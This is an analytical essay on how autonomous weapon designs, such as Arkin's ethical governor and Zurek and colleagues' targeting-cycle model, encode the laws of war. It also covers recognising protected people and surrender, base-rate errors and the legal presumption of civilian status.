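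Another field gives the constraint's class, such as proportionality or military necessity. The origin and descriptions are for people to read. The software uses the type, the active flag and the logical form, which describes the situation in which the constraint applies.

In this example the logical form does not match the full description. The description bans attacks on cultural property, whereas the formula bans attacks on anything near it, which is stricter. The formula also leaves out the Hague Convention's waiver for military necessity. And because the formula applies only to identified targets, another part of the program has to prevent an attack on an unidentified object beside a museum.

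The design stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and the full design requires two-key permission to change them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may or must use its weapons on a particular mission. In this design, the laws of war supply only prohibitions. The rules of engagement can add more prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area, and only they can create an obligation to fire.

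To apply the constraints, the governor first turns sensor data, mission data and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It generates these afresh for each proposal. It then works through four steps:

1. It checks that the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold set before the mission.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If the logical form of even one is true, it blocks the attack.
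3. It evaluates the active obligations. If none is true, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for a way of attacking that keeps harm to an acceptable level, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

The first step rests on what the designers call a major assumption, that accurate identification of targets is achievable in war.

### Propositional logic and the obligation to fire

The designers' diagram labels the application of constraints "deontic logic", but the prototype used propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Propositional logic has no operators for obligation or prohibition. Instead, each rule has a type field that marks it as an obligation or a prohibition, and the program treats the two types differently.

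This simplification keeps the governor from getting stuck in an endless search for a proof, because a program can always work out whether a propositional formula is true from the truth or falsity of its parts. It also avoids the contradiction between a duty to strike and a duty to hold fire. The governor checks prohibitions first and ends the process if the attack violates one, so no mission order can override the law.

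Propositional logic cannot express "for every", so a rule about every person within range has to become a single assertion, such as "a protected person is nearby". The software that produces the assertion must then determine whether anyone in range is protected. The published description also does not specify how the interpreter treats a missing assertion. If it treats one as false, as many logic programs do, a hospital missing from the map will not trigger a prohibition.

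As the previous section explained, a list of bans never implies that anything is permitted. The third step deals with this by deriving the governor's permission to fire from an obligation. This is more restrictive than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody is obliged to make. The governor has no category of optional attacks, so if a truck is a lawful target but no mission rule requires its destruction, the governor blocks the attack.

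The mission rules determine how restrictive this is in practice. One obligation in the demonstrations was to engage enemy convoys. With a rule that broad, almost every convoy passes the third step, so protecting nearby civilians depends on the prohibitions and the search.

### The search and the table of tolerated harm

A component called the collateral damage estimator performs the search. It starts with the most effective weapon and checks each position from which the robot could release it. It rejects positions where releasing the weapon would break a prohibition, estimates the harm from the others, and keeps the least harmful one. If that one is still too harmful given the target's importance, it repeats the process with a less effective weapon. The designers say Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, a version of the doctrine of double effect, guides this step.

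The published procedure doesn't always find the least harmful option, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position. If the most effective weapon would kill two civilians and the table allows two, the program selects it even if a weaker weapon would also destroy the target and kill nobody. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the choice of means, so a lawful version would have to compare all the suitable weapons before choosing.

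The estimate of harm, which the designers call "carnage", also covers more than the proportionality rule does. It includes damage to structures and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, while the rule counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects. In the truck case, the governor would count the person's death even if he were a fighter the weapon could lawfully attack.

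A table determines how much harm is acceptable. It rates the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
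| 5 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe these values as purely hypothetical, but the table shows how the decision is structured. Each forbidden cell in the first four rows is a threshold constraint, because a higher rating for the same target would lift it. The bottom row has no limit, so a target rated 5 can justify "high" harm, however many people that covers. The decision therefore depends heavily on who assigns the rating.

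### The two simulated missions

The designers tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft ordered to find and attack enemy forces inside two approved areas. They set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it. They rated military necessity at 2.

In the first mission, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposes an attack. The governor generates assertions that the target is identified, lies inside an approved area and is near a cultural landmark, since the designers had classed the cemetery as one. The prohibition in the example above applies, so the governor blocks the attack without estimating harm. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how it would have treated civilian mourners.

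In the second, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and a rule requires the aircraft to engage convoys. The search rejects a release position that would damage the hospital. It also rules out damage to the apartment building, because the necessity of the attack is too low to justify it. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

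The hospital and the apartment building both escape damage. The ban on damaging the hospital applies at any level of necessity, but the apartment building is safe only because necessity is rated 2, and a rating of 5 would have allowed the strike. The hospital's protection is again stricter than the rule the designers cite, which says civilian hospitals may not be the "object of attack" and does not mention damage from an attack on something else.

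These missions show that the program can apply its rules in the intended order. They are not evidence that it would prevent unlawful attacks in a real war, because the designers wrote both scenarios, supplied the map and gave the governor correct identifications.

Suppose that in the truck case a mission rule requires the destruction of armed trucks and necessity is again 2. Since the truck is the target, the table determines whether the death of the person beside it is allowed if every release position would kill him. The designers allowed the possible deaths in the taxi at this level, so under the published values the governor would presumably allow his, which is an uncomfortable result. The governor's search would not include waiting for him to leave, because it varies the weapon and the position but not the time.

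### A model built from the targeting cycle

Zurek and colleagues started from the targeting cycle, the procedure that NATO commanders follow when they plan attacks. Commanders set goals, analyse targets, compare weapons, match weapons to targets, carry out the attack and assess the result. Lawyers and planners already apply legal tests at particular points in this cycle. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), identifies those tests and gives a first version of the formulas.

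The model has two parts. The "cognitive" part, which can use machine learning, lists the available options, predicts their results and scores each result. The "reasoning" part applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so that investigators can later see which tests an attack passed or failed. A commander does not have to hand over all the tests and could, for example, judge proportionality personally and leave only the minimisation of harm to a drone.

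An option, which Zurek and colleagues call a decision, combines a target with a weapon, a method of delivery and other details. A filter first removes every option aimed at an unlawful target, such as civilian infrastructure or a person *hors de combat*. Zurek and colleagues assume this filter exists but acknowledge that it would need sophisticated recognition software.

The software then estimates military advantage, A, and civilian welfare, C, for each remaining option. C is inversely proportional to incidental harm, H. The software calculates both A and C as expected values, multiplying the score of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If destroying the truck is worth 10, failing is worth nothing, and the attack has an 80% chance of success, the expected advantage is 8.

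Five tests follow, which can run in parallel.

| Test | An option passes if |
|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | no other option has the same A and a higher C |
| Proportionality | A ≤ p × C |
| Minimisation of harm | no other option has a higher A × C |
| Commander's goals | A, C and any other scores reach the minimums set by the commander |
| Treaties | it has no forbidden feature, such as a banned weapon |

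An option is available only if it passes all five. If several do, the software ranks them by military advantage and takes the highest.

The first test comes from the rule that, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. Zurek and colleagues wrote "similar" as "equal", which makes the test almost useless with precise scores. It would not compare an option with an advantage of 8 to one with 7.99, even if the second spared fifty people. The 2022 version used "approximately equal", which is closer to the treaty, but someone must still decide how large a difference to allow.

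In the proportionality test, p is a coefficient that separates excessive from acceptable harm. The minimisation test is a search for the best ratio of advantage to harm. Since C is the inverse of H, multiplying A by C is the same as dividing A by H.

That ratio doesn't quite match what Article 57 requires. An attack with advantage 60 and harm 9 has a ratio of about 6.7, and one with advantage 6 and harm 1 has a ratio of 6. The test therefore selects the first attack, which does nine times as much harm. "Minimisation" is a misleading name for this, though it may be defensible as a way to get the most advantage per unit of harm.

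The other two tests involve no weighing. The commander's goals are minimum scores, which can include one for civilian welfare, so a commander could set a limit on harm that no advantage can override. The treaty test compares each option's features with a list of forbidden features.

### The truck case in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that striking the truck now has an advantage of 8 and a harm of 4. Waiting lowers the advantage to 6, because the truck might drive off, and the harm to 1, because the person might step away. Suppose also that C equals 1/H, p is 10, and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5 but sets no minimum for civilian welfare.

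| | Strike now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, A | 8 | 6 |
| Harm, H | 4 | 1 |
| Civilian welfare, C = 1/H | 0.25 | 1 |
| Unlawful-target filter | passes | passes |
| Article 57(3) | passes | passes |
| Proportionality: A ≤ 10 × C | fails, 8 > 2.5 | passes, 6 ≤ 10 |
| Minimisation: highest A × C | fails, 2 | passes, 6 |
| Goal: A ≥ 5 | passes | passes |
| Treaties | passes | passes |
| Result | rejected | available |

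Both options pass the filter because both are aimed at the truck. The weapon waits, which seems sensible. However, the proportionality formula gives a strange result when the advantage changes. If waiting had an advantage of 12 instead of 6, with the same harm of 1, it would fail because 12 is more than 10. The formula would make the attack unlawful because it was more valuable, even though it was no more harmful.

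This is the reverse of the legal rule, under which a greater advantage can only make a given harm easier to justify. It is also the reverse of the 2022 version, in which Kwik and colleagues class an option as legal if H ÷ A ≤ p, where p is the maximum harm for each unit of advantage. With a harm of 1, doubling the advantage from 6 to 12 lowers the ratio from about 0.17 to about 0.08, which makes the limit easier to meet.

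The printed formula is also too lenient in some cases. For example, an attack with a harm of 50 and an advantage of only 0.1 passes, because C is 0.02, which makes p × C 0.2, and 0.1 is less than 0.2. If the attack were the only option, it would also pass the minimisation test, and the commander's minimum advantage might be the only thing that stopped it. In the 2022 version, the ratio of harm to advantage would be 500, which would exceed any plausible limit.

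The 2023 formula is almost certainly an error. In the text, Zurek and colleagues describe proportionality as a ban on harm that is excessive in relation to advantage, as they did in 2022. They probably made the mistake when they replaced harm with civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises. The article has at least one other slip of this kind, since the formula numbers in its list of modules are three too high.

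Reversing the inequality to A ≥ 10 × C would not correct it, because the condition would then reject waiting (6 is less than 10) and accept striking now, which is more harmful (8 is more than 2.5). The simplest correction is to use harm again and require H ≤ p × A, with p as in the 2022 paper. If p is 0.5, waiting passes easily and striking now passes exactly at the limit, since 4 = 0.5 × 8. Striking now still fails the minimisation test, so the weapon still waits.

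### When no option remains

Suppose the commander now requires an advantage of 7. Waiting would yield 6, so it fails the goals test. Striking now would yield 8 but fails the minimisation test because waiting has a better ratio. No option remains, even with the corrected proportionality formula and a limit of 0.5.

This happens because the tests run in parallel. Striking now loses to waiting, which the commander has already ruled out. If the software applied the goals test first, it would remove waiting, leaving no alternative to striking, and the corrected proportionality test would allow the strike. A prohibited weapon can cause the same problem. If an option that uses one has the best ratio, it eliminates all the lawful options even though it fails the treaty test itself.

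Zurek and colleagues interpret an empty result as meaning that no attack can satisfy both the military goals and IHL. That would be wrong in this example, because the law requires only feasible precautions, and Kwik and colleagues accept that commanders may reject a precaution that costs too much military advantage. A delay that would defeat the purpose of the attack may not be feasible. The parallel tests are therefore stricter than the authors' own account of the law. This error is safer for civilians because the weapon holds fire, but it might lead commanders to lower their goals or turn off the test.

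The minimisation test also removes every option except those with the best ratio, so the final ranking by military advantage matters only when two or more options tie exactly.

### Zero harm and uncertain harm

Suppose the person walks away and the weapon can destroy the truck without harming anyone. H is then 0, and 1 divided by 0 is undefined, so a program might stop with an error or treat C as infinite. If C is infinite, every harmless option with any advantage, however small, has the same infinite product and beats every harmful option. Doing nothing has neither harm nor advantage, so its product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

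The 2022 formula can handle zero harm, because 0 divided by 6 is 0, but it fails when the advantage is zero. The condition H ≤ p × A works in both cases because it involves no division. Kwik and colleagues allow the software to skip the tests for proportionality and minimisation where no civilian harm is possible, as in an area that contains only military forces.

Because the model defines civilian welfare, C, as the inverse of harm, the software would also choose a gamble with civilian lives over a certain harm with the same average. If one attack has a certain harm of 5 and another has an equal chance of a harm of 1 or 9, the average harm is the same. But the average welfare is 0.2 for the first attack and about 0.56 for the second, which is the welfare the model would assign to a certain harm of only 1.8. If there were even a small chance that an attack would hurt nobody, the average would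 include 1 divided by 0 and become infinite.

The model can also exclude results that don't have a reasonable chance of happening. This makes the calculation easier, but it can leave out rare disasters. For example, a 1% chance of killing fifty people adds half a death to the expected harm, but a 2% cut-off would exclude it.

A different definition of civilian welfare could solve the first two problems. The article says only that welfare is inversely proportional to harm and doesn't specify how to represent the scores. The simplest solution is again to use expected harm directly.

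### What the authors tested

In their 2022 workshop paper, Kwik and colleagues explain how others might verify such a system, but they report no experiments. The cognitive part would need statistical tests of its sensors, predictions and scores for each task the weapon might perform. The reasoning part would need a formal and legal examination of the rules, which they leave for later work.

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, a December 2022 conference paper by the same three researchers and Mohajeriparizi, presents a formal model and "an experimental verification", according to its abstract. In their 2023 article, Zurek and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on some of the tests. Such experiments can check whether software applies a formula as intended, but not whether the scores for advantage and harm are right. Zurek and colleagues list an experimental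 study of how to obtain those scores as future work.

This gap matters more than the faulty inequality, which takes one line to correct. Zurek and colleagues say that scoring the options is the main difficulty and the most controversial element of their approach.

### Where each design stops forbidding and starts weighing

In both designs, a filter removes attacks aimed at protected people before any weighing begins. The ban is therefore absolute in the sense used earlier, provided the identification is correct. The designs differ mainly in how they treat protected people and places near a lawful target.

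| | Ethical governor | Zurek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack aimed at a surrendered fighter | forbidden | forbidden |
| Incidental damage to a hospital | forbidden | weighed |
| Incidental damage to homes | weighed, using a table | weighed, using a ratio |
| Reason to fire | a mission rule that requires it | enough advantage to meet the commander's goals |
| Waiting | not part of the search | can be one of the options |
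| Fixed limit on harm | none in the table when necessity is 5 | possible, as one of the commander's goals |

If Zurek and colleagues' software were applied to the case of the convoy near the hospital, the filter would let through every option aimed at the convoy. Damage to the hospital would lower the score for civilian welfare, but with the corrected formula a large enough advantage could outweigh it. This approach follows the IHL distinction between direct attack and incidental harm more closely than the governor does. The governor protects the hospital more strongly than the rule its designers cite requires, which is allowed because an armed force may adopt rules stricter than the law.

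Extending the filter gives the enemy more possible shields, because a convoy can be parked beside any place that no attack may damage. The governor's published design does not discuss this. A commander who kept losing targets this way would have a reason to deactivate the constraint, and each record has a flag that allows it.

Putting too little in the filter has the opposite risk. If the person in the truck case is surrendering, his protection depends on whether the software counts harm to him and how much weight it gives that harm.

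### A common scale for advantage and civilian life

Critics of these calculations object that military advantage and civilian life have no common unit. Nobody can say how many lives a truck is worth, they argue, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless result. Zurek and colleagues accept that human commanders do not need to quantify either, while a program does.

They reply that commanders already compare the two. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, and a simple formula can express this. In harder cases, commanders may disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside, and about whether to attack either building if the enemy's high command is meeting there. The law allows for this disagreement because its test is how a reasonable attacker would judge the situation. A commander who attacks the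 hotel has to state the expected advantage and harm and show that the judgement was not unreasonable, but does not have to explain the weight given to each waiter or junior officer.

The example of five deaths and ten compares harm with harm, so it does not answer the objection. The hotel example is more relevant because it shows that people can decide whether a particular advantage justifies a particular harm, which they must be able to do for the proportionality rule to work at all. So advantage and harm are comparable in at least some cases.

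A formula that divides advantage by harm also needs a fixed zero on the advantage scale. Suppose one attack has an advantage of 8 and a harm of 4, and another has an advantage of 1 and a harm of 1. Their ratios are 2 and 1, so the first ranks higher. If the staff had scored advantage on a scale that started two points higher, the advantages would be 10 and 3, the ratios would be 2.5 and 3, and the second attack would rank higher, even though the order of the advantages and the gap between them would be the same. A commander who says only that one target is more important than another has not told the programmer where zero is.

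Zurek and colleagues also describe people's preferences as partial orderings, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. Their model can't represent such pairs, because every score is a real number and any two real numbers can be compared. The software therefore returns an answer even when a commander would say the outcomes can't be compared.

The governor's table avoids part of this problem because it never divides harm by necessity. It only ranks targets by importance and harm by severity, with a verdict for each combination. Someone still has to choose each verdict by judging how much civilian harm a type of target can justify. The categories are also so broad that "low" included the possible deaths of the people in the taxi.

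The numbers in the later model could come from two sources. Experts could write a formula that calculates harm from facts such as the weapon and the number of people nearby. Zurek and colleagues say current systems already do this. Or people could score many imagined results, and a learning algorithm could use those scores to predict how they would score new ones. The working paper *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a weighting model for the comparison and discusses whether it fits the standard of the reasonable commander. In this line of work, military advantage combines more specific scores, such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity.

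Harm is easier to estimate than military advantage because it at least consists of things one can count. The advantage of destroying a truck depends on the rest of the campaign. It may be large if the truck carries the only fuel for an offensive, and close to nothing if a ceasefire begins in an hour. A score fixed before launch cannot take account of news that the weapon never receives. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) lists "global reasoning" as one of three main difficulties for machines that must follow the laws of war, along with the variety of the rules and variation in meaning.

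HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, warns that AI tools for targeting may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and push aside ethical deliberation and legal reasoning. The warning is about tools that advise a commander. With an autonomous weapon, nobody deliberates at the moment of attack, so people have to deliberate earlier, when they choose the scores and the limit. Zurek and colleagues point out that humans influence the result through these choices, but they leave open whether such indirect influence amounts to human control.

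The reply that commanders already make these comparisons therefore supports a more modest program than the one in the article. If reasonable commanders disagree about the limit, no single value of p represents their judgement. Suppose their limits range from 0.3 to 0.6 units of harm for each unit of advantage. All of them would accept waiting, at about 0.17, but only some would accept striking now, at 0.5. A cautious weapon could treat 0.3 as its limit, send anything between 0.3 and 0.6 to a human commander, and hold fire if it could not reach one. This would keep the software from settling a question on which reasonable commanders disagree, though it would not solve the problem of where the scores come from.

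## Recognising protected people and deciding in doubt

The filters in both of those designs rely entirely on another component to identify who is protected. If a weapon recognises nine surrendering soldiers out of ten, even a ban without exceptions does not protect the tenth. The weapon's log would not record a breach, because the weapon had classified him as still fighting.

### Emblems and signals

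Some protected people and places carry a marker. Medical services use the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and cultural property has a blue shield. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, explain that the red cross is simple partly because it had to be quick to reproduce in war. A plain shape in known colours also suits image recognition, though smoke, dirt and darkness can hide it. By the 1970s the ICRC thought a visual emblem alone no longer gave effective protection, and Additional Protocol I added light and radio signals, such as a flashing blue light for medical aircraft at night.

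Protection does not depend on displaying an emblem. A field hospital without a red cross is still protected, and ordinary civilians have no emblem at all. An emblem is therefore good evidence of protection, but its absence is almost no evidence either way. A program that treated everyone without an emblem as unprotected would misclassify nearly every civilian.

Painted emblems are also easy to fake. The ICRC's digital emblem project addresses this problem for computers, not for buildings or people. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, the digital emblem is a cryptographic signature that will certify the identity of digital infrastructure belonging to the Red Cross and Red Crescent and to military and civilian health services. An attacker who probes a hospital's server could verify the signature and learn that IHL protects the server.

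D'Cunha and Vignati describe two further requirements for a digital emblem. No central body should control who displays it, just as none does for the painted version. It should also allow covert inspection, so that someone can check it without alerting the people who display it. A soldier can look at a painted red cross through binoculars without the hospital noticing, and few armed forces would check a digital emblem if doing so gave away their presence.

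The project was still at the prototype stage in 2026. On 9 July, the ICRC presented a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and several national Red Cross societies have tested it. The phase that began then will take several years. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes the emblem's format and how others can decide whether to trust it, but it is a draft and not an agreed internet standard. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, lists its technical report *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* as "under study" and due in January 2028. States would then still have to write the emblem into law by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol.

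Critics fear that such an emblem would point attackers to soft targets, or that attackers would use it to disguise their own operations, SecurityWeek reports. On the first worry, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people might have feared in 1864 that a red cross would draw fire to ambulances, but the opposite proved true. His colleague Philippe Stoll says in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that an emblem cannot stop an attack, but attackers can no longer claim that they didn't know. This matters for autonomous weapons because Article 41 protects people whom the attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat*. Making a sign easier for machines to read makes a machine's failure to detect it harder to excuse.

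None of this helps the person beside the truck, who has no emblem of any kind.

### Statuses that depend on conduct

Soldiers can become *hors de combat* without putting on any marker. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British non-profit, lists the captured, the wounded, the surrendering, and people left defenceless by unconsciousness or shipwreck. A camera can detect a body on the ground, but to apply the rule, the weapon has to determine whether the person is unconscious, asleep, hiding or taking aim.

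Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 interpretive guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to cause enough military harm, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side against another. A farmer digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing an irrigation pipe. The two acts look much the same from above and differ in his purpose. Zurek and colleagues concede that direct participation may be quite difficult for a real system to identify, but they are more hopeful about simpler tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones.

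### Sparrow's argument about surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow was one of the first to examine surrender in depth. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he grants that machines can tell a tank from a car but argues that surrender would still be hard for them to recognise.

Perception is part of the difficulty. A weapon might identify soldiers by looking for people close to a firearm, but a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet still fits that description. The weapon has to recognise what he is doing as well as identify him as a soldier, often through smoke and in poor light.

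Interpreting signs of surrender is harder still, because they vary between countries and types of unit. A tank crew typically reverses the turret, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends his signal to be so clear that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. If he is sincere, the act of signalling itself changes his status, much as saying "I do" in the right setting makes someone married.

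A soldier who raises his hands may not be sincere. Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is a standard example of perfidy. If a weapon accepted every raised hand, soldiers could put their hands up whenever it approached and start fighting again when it left. Otherwise, it would have to assess sincerity, which is much harder than recognising the gesture. Suppose a unit raises its hands, opens fire once the weapon turns away, and then raises its hands again. Before attacking, the weapon would have to determine with confidence that the first surrender was a trick and that the second is one too.

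Sparrow adds a complication suggested by Shane Dunn, an Australian defence scientist. A drone cannot take prisoners, so soldiers who surrender to one when no troops are nearby might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. If this became common, each side might begin to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

How reliable the weapon must be depends partly on why attacking surrendering soldiers is wrong. If the ban exists to reduce suffering, the weapon need only do as well as real soldiers do in the field. But real soldiers are sometimes careless and fall short of what armies already expect of them. If a surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked, the weapon should do at least as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, because the army owes him no less when it sends a machine. Sparrow also considers requiring near-perfection, on the ground that a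 machine need not share the limits that excuse human mistakes, but he does not choose between these standards.

### Ways round the problem

If a human had to approve every attack, the weapon would not need to recognise surrender itself. But it would no longer be autonomous, and it could not attack without communications or faster than its operator could think. Armed forces want both abilities. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

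John Canning, an early participant in the US debate, proposed limiting autonomous weapons to certain targets, such as unmanned systems, units that are firing, or weapons rather than people. A unit that is firing has not surrendered. But Sparrow expects that troops would quickly learn to stop firing when the weapon came near, a lawful tactic that would leave it little to attack. Aiming at a gun rather than its crew doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the strike can still kill the crew.

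Another option is a surrender beacon, a device that sends an agreed radio signal. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one, but Sparrow finds it hard to imagine every infantry soldier having one, and wildly implausible that militias would. The weapon would still have to read gestures unless the law recognised beacons as the only way to surrender. In that case, a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to the weapon at all.

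Sparrow is most hopeful about confining the weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to detect, such as attacks on submerged submarines. He also thinks the time between launch and strike matters. If a ship surrenders after the enemy has fired a torpedo at it, its destruction is tragic but not a crime, because the ship was a legitimate target at launch. He says a weapon launched at a few observed targets is on a "tight leash", and one that searches a wide area for a long time is on a "long leash".

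On a long leash, nobody has checked whether the particular target has surrendered, and the weapon cannot check reliably. Using such a weapon might therefore breach the ban on denying quarter. This depends on whether the ban only stops commanders from deliberately refusing surrender or also requires them to preserve a real opportunity for it. Sparrow says he remains conflicted. The weapon in the truck case is on a fairly long leash, because its operators chose a type of vehicle and an area but never saw this truck.

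### How far the replies succeed

One reply compares machines with the people they would replace. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, compares the ability of autonomous weapons and human soldiers to comply with IHL. Sparrow credits Ronald Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, with an eloquent defence of this comparative standard. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) considers the objection that autonomous weapons cannot read the subtle cues of civilian status, surrender and incapacity. It concludes that such weapons, despite "very real limitations", are a step towards less brutal war.

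Comparing machines with soldiers is fair if the aim is to reduce wrongful deaths, but it requires error rates for both. Soldiers' failures to recognise surrender are hard to count, because the people killed cannot testify that they had surrendered. A high average accuracy can also hide a machine's failures. If one fighter in a hundred is surrendering when a weapon detects him, a program that always answers "not surrendering" is right 99% of the time but attacks every person who surrenders.

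Another reply is that machine vision has improved. Sparrow wrote that even the best software of 2015 could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system. Software that detects people and estimates their posture is much better now, which weakens the perceptual half of his argument more than the half about meaning.

One legal reply is that Article 41 does not require a weapon to know whether a person really intends to surrender. It protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a weapon could accept every conventional sign of surrender and leave someone else to judge whether it is sincere. The drawback is that people would fake surrender to fool it. That risk is more tolerable for a machine, which would lose a target or at worst be destroyed, than for a soldier, who may die. This argument is weaker when the weapon is defending troops who will die if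 it holds fire.

### Base rates

Even a good classifier makes most of its mistakes about the larger group. Suppose an area contains 50 fighters and 950 civilians, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about each group. On average, it flags 47.5 fighters correctly and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians as fighters, which is also 47.5 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a probability:

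P(fighter | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

The classifier is working as designed. Its 95% is how often it is right about a person whose status is already known, but using it in a weapon requires knowing how often a person it flags is a fighter. That depends on the base rate, the share of fighters in the population.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | People flagged | Flagged people who are civilians |
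|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.5 | 91% |
| 50 | 95 | 50% |
| 500 | 500 | 5% |

The same software can therefore be tolerable on a front line but disastrous in a town. A test in one place is little help in predicting how the software will perform in another unless the testers report the error rate for each group separately and the users know who is likely to be there.

In the original example, for 95% of flagged people to be fighters, the classifier could flag only 2.5 of the 950 civilians, an error rate of about 0.26%. A second check could achieve this if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. People flagged twice would then include about 45 fighters and 2.4 civilians. But errors are seldom independent, because a long-handled tool that looks like a rifle to one camera will probably look like one to another.

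### A check that can only stop attacks

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose using recognition software only to prevent attacks. People choose the targets, and the software stops the attack if it recognises something the law plainly protects, such as a red cross or a surrendering soldier. It never suggests targets or certifies that an attack is lawful. They call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with "maximally-just" designs such as Arkin's governor, which try to judge whether the whole attack is lawful.

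Suppose soldiers in the same area choose 50 people to attack, 40 of them fighters and 10 civilians. The classifier now checks only these 50 people and stops the attack on anyone it classifies as a civilian.

| | Software chooses from the crowd | People choose, no check | People choose, software can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 50 | 38.5 |
| Attacks on civilians | 47.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Fighters wrongly spared by the software | 2.5 | none | 2 |

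Most of the improvement over the first column comes from the base rate. The soldiers have already narrowed 1,000 people to a group in which four out of five are fighters, and an authorising system applied only to this group would produce the same figures. The two kinds of system differ in the effects of their mistakes. If authorising software misclassifies a civilian as a fighter, it causes an attack that nobody had chosen, whereas a protective check that makes the same mistake fails to stop an attack that people had already chosen. A protective check can also wrongly stop a lawful attack, which loses military advantage rather than a protected life, although soldiers who needed the attack might die.

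The figures overstate the proposal's benefit in one respect, because the classifier in the table recognises civilians in general, while Scholz and Galliott's software would recognise only those with a clear sign of protection. If three of the ten civilians displayed such a sign, the check would save about three, and the weapon would attack the other seven.

The claim that a missed sign makes nothing worse also assumes that the check does not change how soldiers choose targets. Soldiers who trust the software may look less carefully. If the check saves about three in ten of the civilians chosen as targets, its benefit disappears once soldiers mistakenly choose 14 civilians where they would have chosen 10 without it. A weak check therefore needs rules against relying on it, and an attack that passes should not be recorded as "cleared" or anything similar.

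An enemy could exploit the check by painting red crosses on ammunition stores, which is unlawful but easy. Markers that a machine can authenticate would make this harder. A human override would also make it harder, but it would let a commander dismiss a correct warning.

The system as described is not an autonomous weapon, because people select the targets, but it could be a component of one. In the truck case, other software selects the truck and the check looks for an emblem or raised hands near it. If it detects raised hands, it stops the strike. This is stricter than the absolute legal ban, since the person is not the target. If it detects neither, that is not a reason to attack, because the person might be a civilian with his hands in his pockets.

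### How much doubt triggers the rule

Article 50(1)'s presumption of civilian status can hardly apply whenever there is any doubt, because certainty is rare in war and the rule would then forbid most attacks on people. In its 2003 Galić judgment, on the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a test of reasonableness. Under this test, an attacker must not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant.

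Some states have narrowed the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the reasonably available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. France made a similar statement about the safety of troops.

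The United States used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post on West Point's Articles of War law blog, quotes the earlier Law of War Manual, which warned that such a presumption would require a degree of certainty that "would not account for the realities of war". The manual still ruled out attacks on civilians based on merely hypothetical or speculative considerations.

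The July 2023 update, apparently still the current version, reversed this position, as Lawfare explains. Decision-makers must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The US Department of Defense refers to good-faith assessments of that information. In an Articles of War post on practical concerns, a former combat soldier and military lawyer objects that the update gives no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. A second post in the same series disputes Michael Meier's view that the presumption already reflected US practice.

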